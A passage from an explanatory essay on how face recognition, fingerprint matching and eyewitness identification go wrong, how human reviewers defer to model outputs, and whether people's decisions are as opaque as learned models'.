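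These results are far better than one candidate in three, but they apply to good photographs. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes the low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people. Security cameras often record faces from above, in bad light and at low resolution. NIST also found that for at least 5% of images, programs often ranked the right person first but with a score low enough that it could have been a false match, and a person then had to decide.

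People find it difficult to match faces in photographs. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared seven super-recognisers with examiners and students. When judging whether two photographs showed the same person, super-recognisers averaged 97% accuracy, examiners 90% and students 82%. When picking the right face, if any, from a list of candidates like those that software returns, they averaged 76%, 69% and 46%. The differences between super-recognisers and examiners could easily be due to chance, but both groups were wrong about a quarter of the time or more on the second task. That task is also common, because officers now often use face recognition in investigations. *Selecting police super-recognisers* gives this as the reason its tests included look-alikes chosen by software.

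Specialists have some sense of when they are likely to be right. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that more confident people in both groups tended to be more accurate. But examiners used the whole seven-point confidence scale, while super-recognisers mostly gave highly confident answers. A court that hears "I am certain" should therefore ask how often that witness is wrong when saying so, much as it would need to know what a program's score of 0.96 means in practice.

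### Fingerprints

Fingerprint examiners seem better able to give reasons, because they compare specific features, such as the points where a ridge ends or splits. In a 2011 study, Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. One print in each pair was a mark like those left at crime scenes. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons between different fingers, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5% of comparisons between prints of the same finger.

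About seven months later, the researchers gave 72 of the examiners some of the same pairs again. Examiners repeated 89% of their matches and 90% of their exclusions. When they changed a decision, they usually changed it to "inconclusive" rather than the opposite answer. No examiner repeated a false match, so a second, independent examination might catch many such errors.

Programs that search clean fingerprints are now extremely accurate. Biometric Update's *Identy joins NIST fingerprint biometrics performance evaluation with strong results* reports that one company's program missed 0.01% of people in NIST's tests when it had prints from all ten fingers, with one false match per 1,000 searches. Another program missed 0.03% when it searched 1.6 million images using only index fingers, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale*. Neither figure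 applies to smudged marks from crime scenes. For such marks, NIST plots misses against false matches at every threshold, because no single number can describe a program's accuracy.

The best-known fingerprint mistake followed the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, which killed about 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and an FBI computer search produced 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner declared a match, two colleagues agreed, and so did an independent expert whom the court appointed for Mayfield. The Spanish police doubted the match from the start. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police identified the print as an Algerian man's. The US government later apologised and paid Mayfield $2 million.

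The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2006 that the two men's prints were unusually similar, a risk when searching a huge database. He also found that the examiners had reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print, and once they had seen it, began to find features in the mark that were not there. They attributed a part that did not fit to a separate touch. They justified the identification with a list of matching features, some of which they had derived from the identification itself.

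Itiel Dror and colleagues used the case in a small experiment in 2006. They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield. In fact, it was a pair the examiner himself had declared a match about five years earlier. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by his original answer.

This is close to a counterfactual test on a person, with the same examiner and the same prints but a different story. Ulery's figures suggest that about one in ten decisions would have changed without the story, whereas four in five did with it. But the study had only five examiners, and they had heard of a notorious mistake. In a second study, Dror and David Charlton gave six examiners more ordinary background information, such as a suspect's confession, and found that 4 of 24 decisions changed. Two of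 24 changed with no added information, so the effect of context could have been chance.

### Witnesses who defend the wrong choice

A witness who picks a man out of a line-up normally has to explain the choice later. Psychologists have tested what happens if someone swaps the chosen photograph before the explanation, as in the earlier choice-blindness experiments with photographs of faces. In a 2013 field study, two researchers pretending to be tourists talked to 71 pedestrians, who then tried to pick each of them out of six photographs. The pedestrians had to justify both choices, but for one choice they saw a face they had not picked. By the end, 40.8% had still not noticed the swap.

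*'This Is the Person You Selected'* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) reports laboratory experiments in which people watched films of minor crimes. In one, 34 people chose the actor they found most sympathetic, which was a preference rather than an identification. When the researchers swapped the chosen face for another, 27% did not notice at once and 21% had still not noticed by the end. In three other experiments, people picked out faces they had seen in the films and were shown a swapped face immediately afterwards. About a third missed the swap at first, but almost everyone reported noticing something by the end.

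Participants missed many more swaps after a delay. Another 52 people identified the culprits, came back two days later and imagined explaining their choices to a judge. They missed 68% of the swaps at first and 39% even after questioning. Real trials usually take place months after a line-up, but real witnesses may try harder than students who have watched a film.

Warning people does not seem to make them more likely to notice that the face they picked from a line-up has been swapped for another. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018) told some of their 119 participants that procedural errors could occur. Those warned beforehand noticed swaps sooner, but no more of them noticed overall. People are much better at spotting some changes than others. In earlier work that the paper describes, between 71% and 82% missed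 a swap from one face to another, but only 12% to 18% missed the change when they had rejected the whole line-up and researchers later showed them a face they had supposedly picked.

In the case of Bernard Maughan, a witness said he thought the man was number six, but the official running the line-up wrote down number seven, who was the suspect, and read the sentence back. Neither the witness nor the solicitor who was present objected. The witness's memory was not enough to correct the error, which, as Sagana and colleagues recount, came to light two years later when the defendant's solicitor reviewed the tapes.

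### When a witness's confidence is informative

Jurors tend to believe confident witnesses, and in some conditions they are right to. In a 2017 review, John Wixted and Gary Wells concluded that a witness who is highly confident at the first line-up is usually correct if the police followed good procedure. The line-up should contain only one suspect, who does not stand out. The witness should know that the culprit may not be there, the officer running the line-up should not know who the suspect is, and someone should record the witness's confidence straight away. Other researchers have objected that courts can rarely be sure all these conditions were met, and that even confident witnesses may be less reliable if they had a poor view.

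A witness's confidence at trial is a much weaker sign of accuracy than confidence at the first identification, because it can grow for reasons unrelated to memory. In a 1998 experiment, Wells and Amy Bradfield showed people a film of a gunman and then a line-up that did not include him, so everyone who picked someone was wrong. Those who were then told they had identified the suspect remembered having been more certain when they chose, and having had a better view, than people who were told nothing.

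*(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which this may have contributed to a conviction. Sheryl Hilde survived a shooting at an Oregon campsite in 2003. At different times she said that the gunman was Samuel Lawson, a man she had seen there, that the gunman was the pilot of the rescue helicopter, and that she had not seen the gunman's face. She twice failed to pick Lawson out of a line-up. After police had asked her leading questions and later had her review her answers, she became convinced that Lawson was the gunman, and at the trial she said that she "always knew it was him". The jury convicted Lawson, and prosecutors dropped the case after he won an appeal.

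A program's similarity score for two stored photographs stays the same whether or not a detective is pleased with the result. But the score can still mislead jurors, who may take a similarity of 0.96 to mean a 96% chance of guilt.

### Arrests after a face match

In September 2026 Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, an American research group, counted at least 16 people whom police had wrongly arrested because of a face match, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months*. The true number is unknown because police do not always disclose that they used the software. Mistaken witnesses have done more documented harm. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, found mistaken identifications by witnesses in about two-thirds of the first 375 American cases in which DNA evidence cleared someone.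 But witnesses have been identifying suspects for far longer than the software has, so the comparison does not show which method is riskier per case.

Many of these arrests happened because police treated a possible match as an identification. Robert Dillon was arrested although he lived more than 300 miles from the Florida restaurant where a man had tried to lure a child. According to his lawsuit, described in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, the software included him in a list of possible matches for a grainy image, and the officer treated the match as near-certain. The officer allegedly did not consider that witnesses had described the man as a regular customer.

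Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail in Maryland, a state she had never visited, after a bank investigator sent police her name from a facial recognition search. The Washington Post's *'That wasn't me'* reports that an officer told her it was "very obvious" that she was the woman in the pictures. The detective had based his warrant application on his own comparison of the photographs. According to Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents her, called this check worthless because the search had selected her for her resemblance to the suspect.

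Police departments can respond differently to the same facial-recognition match. Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota. She alleges that Fargo police relied on a Clearview match alone, without checking her travel or bank records, and that police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match but declined to bring charges because nothing else supported it. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that her complaint also cites local police policies and vendors' disclaimers against relying on a match alone. If she is right, her arrest depended on how Fargo police used the match.

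Some officers have trusted a match over plain evidence against it. In 2023 a casino's system in Reno, Nevada, supposedly matched Jason Killinger to a banned customer with 100% certainty. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. A police officer explained these away by supposing that Killinger had an accomplice at the licensing office, and arrested him. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

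Even a correct match can lead police to the wrong man. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes a case in Jacksonville, Florida, in which someone posing online as a supermarket manager sent the manager's photographs to an undercover officer. Police used face recognition to identify the man in the photographs and arrested him for trying to entice a child. The software had matched the face correctly, but the police had not found out who sent the photographs.

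### What the defence can find out

American prosecutors usually treat a face match as a lead and do not present it at trial. The jury hears from a witness who picked the defendant out of a line-up, or an officer who compared the photographs. If police put the defendant in the line-up because software found him similar to the culprit, an honest witness may well pick him too. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a face match. Under a 2024 settlement with him, the city's police may not arrest someone solely on the basis of a line-up that followed from a face match.

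Courts have disagreed about what a defendant may learn about a face recognition search. In 2018 a Florida appeals court ruled against Willie Lynch, whom police had identified as a drug dealer with the help of face recognition. Lynch wanted the photographs of the other possible matches. The court held that he had not shown that those photographs would have changed the result of his trial. The analyst had testified that the software gave Lynch's photograph one star, but she did not know how many stars were possible.

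A New Jersey appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in 2023, in *State v. Arteaga*. New York police had run a robber's image through facial recognition software and identified Francisco Arteaga as a possible match, and two witnesses then picked him out of photographs. The court ordered prosecutors to disclose information about the software and its error rates, the original image and any edits, the database, the other possible matches and the analyst's qualifications. It accepted that Arteaga needed this information to challenge both the software and the investigation that had relied on it.

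Most of that list would be useful even to someone who could not understand the network. If an analyst had brightened the image or filled in part of the face, the defence could ask for a new search with the original. The other candidates might include a man who lived near the shop. An expert with a working copy of the program and the database could remove Arteaga's photograph and see whether the next candidate scored almost as high, and she would learn much more from that than from the network's parameters.

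Later rulings have mostly concerned what police must tell a judge before an arrest or search. In early 2025, Wilkins's *Police Use of Facial Recognition Backfires Spectacularly* reported that a judge in Cleveland had excluded evidence in a murder case because the search warrant depended on a Clearview match. Prosecutors appealed.

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit proceed against the detective who had him arrested over a forged cheque. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects officials from such claims. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the judge was deciding only whether the case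 could continue if Osorio's account was true.

According to that account, the detective told the court that he had found Osorio's photograph using "investigative tools" and that it matched the man on video. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that the two men had little in common except that both were Black and had facial hair, and that Osorio was at work in Nebraska at the time. The stated reason looked like an ordinary human comparison, so the judge who issued the warrant could not have known to ask about the software. The ACLU says some police deliberately avoid recording their use of AI. New Jersey legislators are considering a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

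A defendant's lawyer can cross-examine an eyewitness without a special order. The lawyer can ask how far away she was, how good the light was, what she first told the police and what they told her. Her answers reveal the conditions in which she made the identification, and a lawyer needs similar facts about the image and the database to challenge a software match. The lawyer can also ask the witness how she recognised the defendant, but cannot usefully ask the software. However, people explain why they chose a face just as readily when they did not choose it, so her explanation is weak evidence of how she made the identification.

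A witness's identification is also hard to repeat, because the first one can affect the next. Cochran and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces, then chose again later. People normally repeated their first choice 93% of the time, but only 57% of the time if the researchers had swapped it for the other face in between. Results for line-ups are mixed. In two of the 2014 experiments, the people who saw swapped faces did not switch to them the next day. A court therefore learns most from a recording of the first line-up, including what the witness said and how sure she was. For a software match, the court needs the original image, the full list of candidates and access to the version of the program that police used.

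## When a person approves a model's output

In many of these uses, a person signs off on a model's output. A loan officer opens the baker's application, sees a poor risk score, refuses her, and writes that she has been trading for less than two years. He may believe that this was his reason. But if he would have approved the same application with a good score, the score was at least part of the basis for his decision, and he may have settled on the trading history only when he needed a reason to write down.

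The bank cannot find out what the officer would have decided without seeing the model's score, so his letter and the stored score do not show whether he made the decision himself or passed on the model's.

### The approval-rate test

An institution can still find out how much its reviewers' approval is worth. It mixes some wrong outputs into their ordinary work, without telling them which, and calculates a likelihood ratio:

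(share of correct outputs approved) / (share of wrong outputs approved)

Suppose Ann and Ben each review 1,000 outputs from a model that is right 90% of the time. Ann approves 98% of the correct outputs and 95% of the wrong ones, so the ratio of her approval rates is 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. Ben also approves 98% of the correct outputs but only 20% of the wrong ones, so his ratio is 4.9.

| | Ann | Ben |
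|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs approved, out of 900 | 882 | 882 |
| Wrong outputs approved, out of 100 | 95 | 20 |
| Share of approved outputs that are correct | 90.3% | 97.8% |

Without any review, 90% of the outputs would be correct, so Ann's approval adds almost nothing. A manager who only counted how often each reviewer agreed with the model would see 98% for Ann and 90% for Ben, and might think Ben was the weaker reviewer.

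The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, because reviewers who catch absurd mistakes may still miss plausible ones. Somebody also has to know the right answers. That is easy with photographs of known people, but harder with loans, since a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

A ratio near 1 shows that approval is uninformative, but not why. Ann may be copying the model, or she may be judging every case herself, but badly. To tell these apart, researchers show different people the same case with different outputs.

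### The same faces with different labels

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of face photographs. Some volunteers saw only the faces, while others also saw a label that they believed came from a computer or another person. The label on each pair was "same person" for about half of these volunteers and "different people" for the rest, so the labels contained no information about the faces.

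| Label | Pairs of one person judged "same" | Pairs of two people judged "same" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

Volunteers who saw the label "same person" agreed with it in 72% of the cases where it was right and 25% of the cases where it was wrong, a ratio of 2.9. Volunteers who saw no label answered "same person" in 70% of the cases where that was right and 19% of the cases where it was wrong, a ratio of 3.7. A "same person" answer was therefore weaker evidence of a match when the volunteer had seen that label first.

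The label had a modest effect. Switching it from "different people" to "same person" raised the share of "same" answers by six percentage points for true matches and eight for false ones, so most answers depended on the faces. But nobody could tell from a single form whether the label had changed that volunteer's answer, and a volunteer asked to explain the answer would presumably have talked about the faces.

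Howard and colleagues also tested whether the labels had distracted people from the photographs, and found no clear loss in the volunteers' ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. The labels instead changed how similar two faces had to look before volunteers answered "same". This is like changing a program's threshold, which produces more matches, both right and wrong, when lowered. Labels from a computer and from a person had equal effects, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than a computer's (8%). Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that labels influenced answers more when masks covered part of the faces and made the task harder.

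### Mistakes that people share with the software

Real face-recognition software is right far more often than those labels were, so people have good reason to follow it. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) truthfully told 129 people that a simulated system would be right on 92.3% of the pairs of faces in the task. Participants saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds, gave their own answer, saw the system's answer and then gave a final one.

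The accuracy of Hua's participants rose from 65.3% to 78.9% after they saw the system's answers, but they would have reached 92.3% by copying every answer. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* explains that a person and a system can do better together than either does alone only if the person corrects the system's errors and defers to it when the person is wrong. Hua's participants often did neither. They overruled correct answers, and on the six pairs out of 78 that the system got wrong, their accuracy fell after they saw its answer.

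The published figures imply that participants ended up agreeing with roughly 83% of the system's correct answers and 73% of its wrong ones, so they were only about 1.1 times as likely to agree when it was right. Deference explains only part of their agreement with the wrong answers. On more than half of the trials with the six pairs the system got wrong, participants had already given the same answer before seeing the system's, though six pairs are too few for a precise estimate. The researchers had built the errors from pairs that were hardest for a real face-recognition network to classify, and these were evidently hard for people too. Detectives who check the results of a police search face the same difficulty.

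People followed the system more often when they were unsure, but about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Participants who had only guessed changed their answer to match the system on 30% of trials when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. Those who had felt certain did so on 6.7% of trials in both cases.

### Ranked lists and confidence scores

A search program that ranks candidates can influence an examiner even without declaring a match. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) slipped 3,680 candidate lists into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners and varied the position of the matching print. Examiners spent longer on the print at the top of the list and declared more false matches there, sometimes when the right print was further down the same list.

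The examiners were specialists who believed they were doing real work, so the result is stronger evidence than most laboratory findings. An examiner who wrongly matched the top print could still list the ridge endings that had persuaded him, but he would leave out that he had looked harder at that print because of its position.

Confidence scores can also affect how similar two faces look to people without affecting whom they identify. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 people a robber's face and three candidates, and randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale, people rated the candidate with 98 as more similar to the robber (4.21 on average) than the candidate with 84 (3.20), yet they identified the three candidates about equally often.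 More worryingly, about three-quarters of participants identified one of them, although all three were look-alikes the researchers had found online.

Some fingerprint examiners have proposed removing the scores and shuffling the list before anyone compares the prints. This takes little effort, but the software has to allow it. In *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, Gibb and Riemen (2023) point out that fingerprint systems have traditionally been search tools with little support for recommended working methods. They offer the Dutch national police's system as a model.

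### Who follows bad advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After answering, participants usually received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it in 23% of the rounds with advice.

People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch their answers when an algorithm advised them. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. These rates include both good and bad switches, so a low rate is not in itself a sign of good judgement. But among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose with knowledge and experience of AI, from about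 50% to nearly 70%.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample of similar age who had attended university. The cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to an algorithm's wrong answer, compared with 18.2% for the others. The cadets also made a sensible distinction between advisers, switching nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested.

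Military training may explain the difference, but the study cannot establish that. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar, and they had correctly identified more of the aircraft during practice (77% against 52%). The researchers adjusted for the practice scores but not for every factor that leads people to attend West Point. The test also did not put the cadets under fire or have a commander waiting for their answers.

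People can also rely on a model too little. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment by Max Schemmer and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Without help, they were right 55.5% of the time. With advice from a program that was right 86% of the time, they scored 53.9%, because they kept their own answer in 72% of their disagreements with the program.

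A more accurate model can make its reviewers perform worse. In another study that Buijsman recounts, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate performed worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, and put in less time and effort. An institution therefore has to test the model and its reviewers together to know how accurate the final decisions are.

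### Whether explanations help

An explanation should help a reviewer notice when the model has relied on something foolish, if the reviewer reads it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made their own prediction first, then saw a suggestion from an AI system that was right in about 73% of cases. Most also saw an explanation of which facts had counted for or against the suggestion, presented as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text.

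In the explanation for one case, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. About 87% of the participants who saw that case missed the instruction, even though they had passed an ordinary attention check. The AI had agreed with all of them on that case, so they had little reason to read on. Across the study, participants spent about 46% less time on their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one. This is efficient if the person and the AI rarely make the same mistake, but if they often do, as with Hua's six pairs of faces, reviewers will check least carefully where both are wrong.

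Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what they would have scored by copying the AI. These figures include people who saw no explanation, so the gain is not evidence that explanations helped.

Other recent evidence is no more encouraging, including the analysis of 370 studies that Guo and colleagues cite. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, report that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that make people check the output themselves do better.

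One reason may be that explanations contain little of the information a reviewer needs. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues calculated how much different kinds of information could improve a perfect reasoner's treatment decisions. An explanation that showed a similar patient's case could improve them more than LIME or SHAP scores could, but every explanation helped much less than the patient's own data, so a reviewer such as a doctor or loan officer still has to read the file.

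### What a reviewer can add

The best argument for human review is that people can have information the model lacks. A face-matching program has no access to a suspect's work records, and a credit model may have no input for the flood that closed a bakery for a month. A reviewer who sees an odd case can make a phone call. Most of the laboratory experiments give people only the same photographs or table as the software, so they probably underestimate what a good reviewer could contribute.

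A reviewer can also take responsibility. The baker can complain about a named officer, and the officer's manager can ask him to defend the refusal. But if the officer's employer gives him hundreds of cases a day and expects him to agree with the model, his signature mainly determines who gets the blame. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an army's standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation, not from an individual's bias.

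Buijsman argues that institutions should avoid using people mainly to check a model's output. He would let opaque models support decisions that a person can still explain without explaining the model. A bank might use a model to flag accounts for review and have the officer decide from the accounts. The officer could then give a complete explanation of his decision, though the bank would still need to check that the model was not sending him only accounts from certain districts.

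Whatever the arrangement, a reviewer needs enough time to examine the evidence. Hua's participants were more accurate on their own when they had longer to look, and they changed their answers less often. The study found no significant effect of time on how many of the system's errors they accepted, but it included only two such errors at each speed and could easily have missed an effect. A review lasting seconds leaves no time for a phone call. Reviews of Lavender's target lists were reportedly this short, although Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong.

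More time helps the detective little without independent evidence. A payslip from another state could clear a suspect in a minute, while another hour comparing the two photographs might not. The order in which he sees the evidence also matters. In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, and participants misidentified that candidate most often. The detective should therefore compare the faces before he reads the man's record. Otherwise the record may influence the comparison, and he may wrongly treat the two as independent evidence.

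The reviewer should also make a first judgement before seeing the output. Spillner and colleagues describe several experiments that support this. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found in 2019 that people made better decisions with an algorithm's help if they had first made their own judgement, and Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found in 2022 that people who did this agreed with the AI less often. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that forced people to think, including this one, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though people liked them less. Judging first is only a partial remedy, since the participants who switched to wrong answers about faces and aircraft had all given their own answers first.

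Recording a person's first judgement is useful even when it does not improve the decision, because it makes the basis for the decision easier to find. If the loan officer wrote "refuse, under two years' trading" before the score appeared, the score cannot have produced that judgement, though his real reason might have been that he disliked the baker's district. If he wrote "approve" and changed his mind after seeing the score, the bank can ask him why.

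If the person and the model judge separately, someone else can also combine their answers. Hua and colleagues cite research in which statistically combining independent answers from people and algorithms did better than either alone, as did averaging the answers of face examiners and software. Getting separate judgements takes longer than asking a person to approve an output, and many institutions bought the model to save time. A bank could limit the extra time by withholding the score at first on only a random sample of applications. It could also plant errors in another sample to estimate how reliably its officers catch errors in the rest.

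## Are people and learned models equally opaque?

Courts, regulators and customers often ask for explanations of a model's decisions that they would not ask of a person's. Some philosophers think this is unfair, because people are just as opaque. Hill (2024), in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in three steps:

1. Opaque models are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
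2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque models should be more transparent.
3. Therefore this worry is a mistake.

Hill disputes the argument's second step because he thinks hidden processes are more dangerous in machines than in people. But the argument also fails if its first step is false. That step is a strong claim, because according to Hill its defenders believe a model can be transparent in every way that a person can.

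### Reasons without the workings

The best-known defence of the argument is *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, a 2019 paper by John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan. They support a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions but think many proposals demand the wrong kind. Someone who has spent months choosing a house will usually explain the choice in a few sentences, naming one of three or four factors as decisive, and nobody asks her to describe the activity of her neurons. Judges and officials explain their decisions in much the same way.

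Zerilli and his co-authors use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways to explain what something does. The physical stance explains it by physics and chemistry, the design stance by how its parts work together, and the intentional stance by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. In their example, Mary stays home on Saturday because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. This is a good explanation, although it leaves out everything about her brain.

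They argue that explanations of models should be at the same level. An insurer could tell a driver that her night trips raised her predicted accident risk, and that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. LIME and counterfactual explanations already produce statements like these.

The paper also gives examples of opacity in judges. A judge may decide what outcome would be fair and then search for a precedent that supports it. A judge explaining a sentence may state how much weight he gave each factor, but not how he arrived at those weights. Yet in 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords said it was unacceptable to use an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. No judge could meet that standard if a full explanation has to include the process in his brain.

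Peters objects that Zerilli's team draws a stronger conclusion than its evidence supports. The team shows that people are often wrong about their reasons, then concludes that human decisions are no more transparent than a model's. But people can often be wrong about their reasons and still sometimes be more transparent than a model. In the experiments on self-knowledge, people's accuracy varied greatly between tasks, which ranged from judging identical stockings to judging homes described in a table.

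Zerilli later proposed a measurable standard, under which an explanation of a model should help people predict its outputs at least as accurately as a person's explanation helps them predict that person's decisions. Peters knew of no study that had compared the two. The experiment on choosing schools gives something close to the human figure, since people's stated weights favoured the same school as their fitted weights in about five out of six choices. A bank could calculate a similar figure for its credit model by checking how often an explanation tool's reasons predict the model's decisions on new applications.

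### Why judges seem easier to understand

People may demand less transparency from a judge because they think they already understand how judges decide. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) tested this in three experiments, each with about 400 people. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, their understanding of how a person or an algorithm assesses a defendant's risk of reoffending, evaluates a video interview for a job, or diagnoses a disease from a scan. Half gave the rating straight away, and the other half first had to explain the process in detail.

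| Who decides | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing defendants | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing job interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

After trying to explain the process, participants lowered their ratings of how well they understood human decision-makers by about two points and algorithms by about one. This removed most of the apparent advantage of human decision-makers, though participants still rated their understanding of the recruiter 0.8 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm.

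The researchers think people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that a judge does the same. In another experiment, they told some participants that assessing a defendant's risk is easy and others that it is very hard. When participants tried to explain the judge's process, those told it was easy lost 1.38 points of confidence in their understanding, while the others lost 0.48. For the algorithm, what participants were told had no clear effect on the loss. Asking people to describe how they differed from a radiologist also reduced the illusion, from 1.06 points to 0.36.

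These results help explain why the demands differ, but they are weak evidence that judges and algorithms are equally opaque. The participants had never worked with the judge or the algorithm. A colleague who has read the judge's rulings for years may understand her much better than they did, and an engineer who has tested the algorithm may understand it much better too. Bonezzi and colleagues assume that both are black boxes and investigate why people think otherwise.

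### Networks without beliefs

Explaining a model as if it had beliefs requires some beliefs to attribute to it. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2022 that some networks have none that anyone could identify. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures using 1,200 inputs, each for the colour of a pixel. One of its hidden units might calculate

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

and this number might decide whether the network reports a dog. Nobody can translate it into a belief such as "dogs have four legs". Günther and Kasirzadeh call a network of this kind a proper black box.

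A counterfactual explanation does not solve the problem, because it may hold for only one picture. The network might have reported a dog in this picture if the second pixel had been blue, while in the next picture that pixel may make no difference. Attributing a belief about blue pixels to the network would therefore not help anyone predict what it does, and Dennett allows talk of beliefs only where it helps with prediction. A simpler, approximate explanation might be easier to understand, but nobody could confirm that it was faithful by comparing it with the network's own reasons, since those are unreadable.

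This is a good objection to the claim that such explanations are always available. It is weaker evidence that people are more transparent, because human perception has the same problem. A detective who recognises a face has no beliefs about individual points of light on his retina. The objection also matters less for a credit model whose inputs are income and missed payments, since a bank can at least describe those inputs in ordinary words.

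Other philosophers doubt that it makes sense to attribute beliefs to any of these systems. Vaassen notes that many deny that present algorithms have an intentional level at all. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* considers the view that a reason explanation must show why a decision seemed good to the decision-maker. A tool may report that a short trading history lowered the baker's score, but it cannot give the model's reason for this, because the model has no recognisable concerns. The paper recommends treating the tool's output as a causal explanation. This would be enough if the baker wants to know what to change, but not if she wants a justification.

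Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that explaining a system's design is sometimes better than explaining its behaviour in terms of beliefs. They discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max. One could say that the plane's stability software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down, but investigators needed to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor, which had failed. That software was not a learned model, but engineers can also inspect a neural network's layers, training data and inputs. Nobody can yet examine a loan officer's brain in comparable detail, so in this respect the model is less opaque than the person.

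### Keeping to a stated reason

Peters argues that people have an advantage over models because giving a reason changes how they behave. Once the loan officer has cited the baker's short trading history, colleagues may criticise him for approving other young businesses, so he begins to apply the two-year rule. Philosophers call this process mindshaping, and through it a reason that was false when he gave it can become true of his later decisions.

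A separate explanation tool does not affect the model in this way. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity and a tool that attributes its predictions to age, because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The tool will keep giving the wrong reason until a programmer corrects it. A person who gave the same wrong reason might at least start to decide by age. Developers could force the model to follow the tool's simple explanations, but they would no longer need the complex model.

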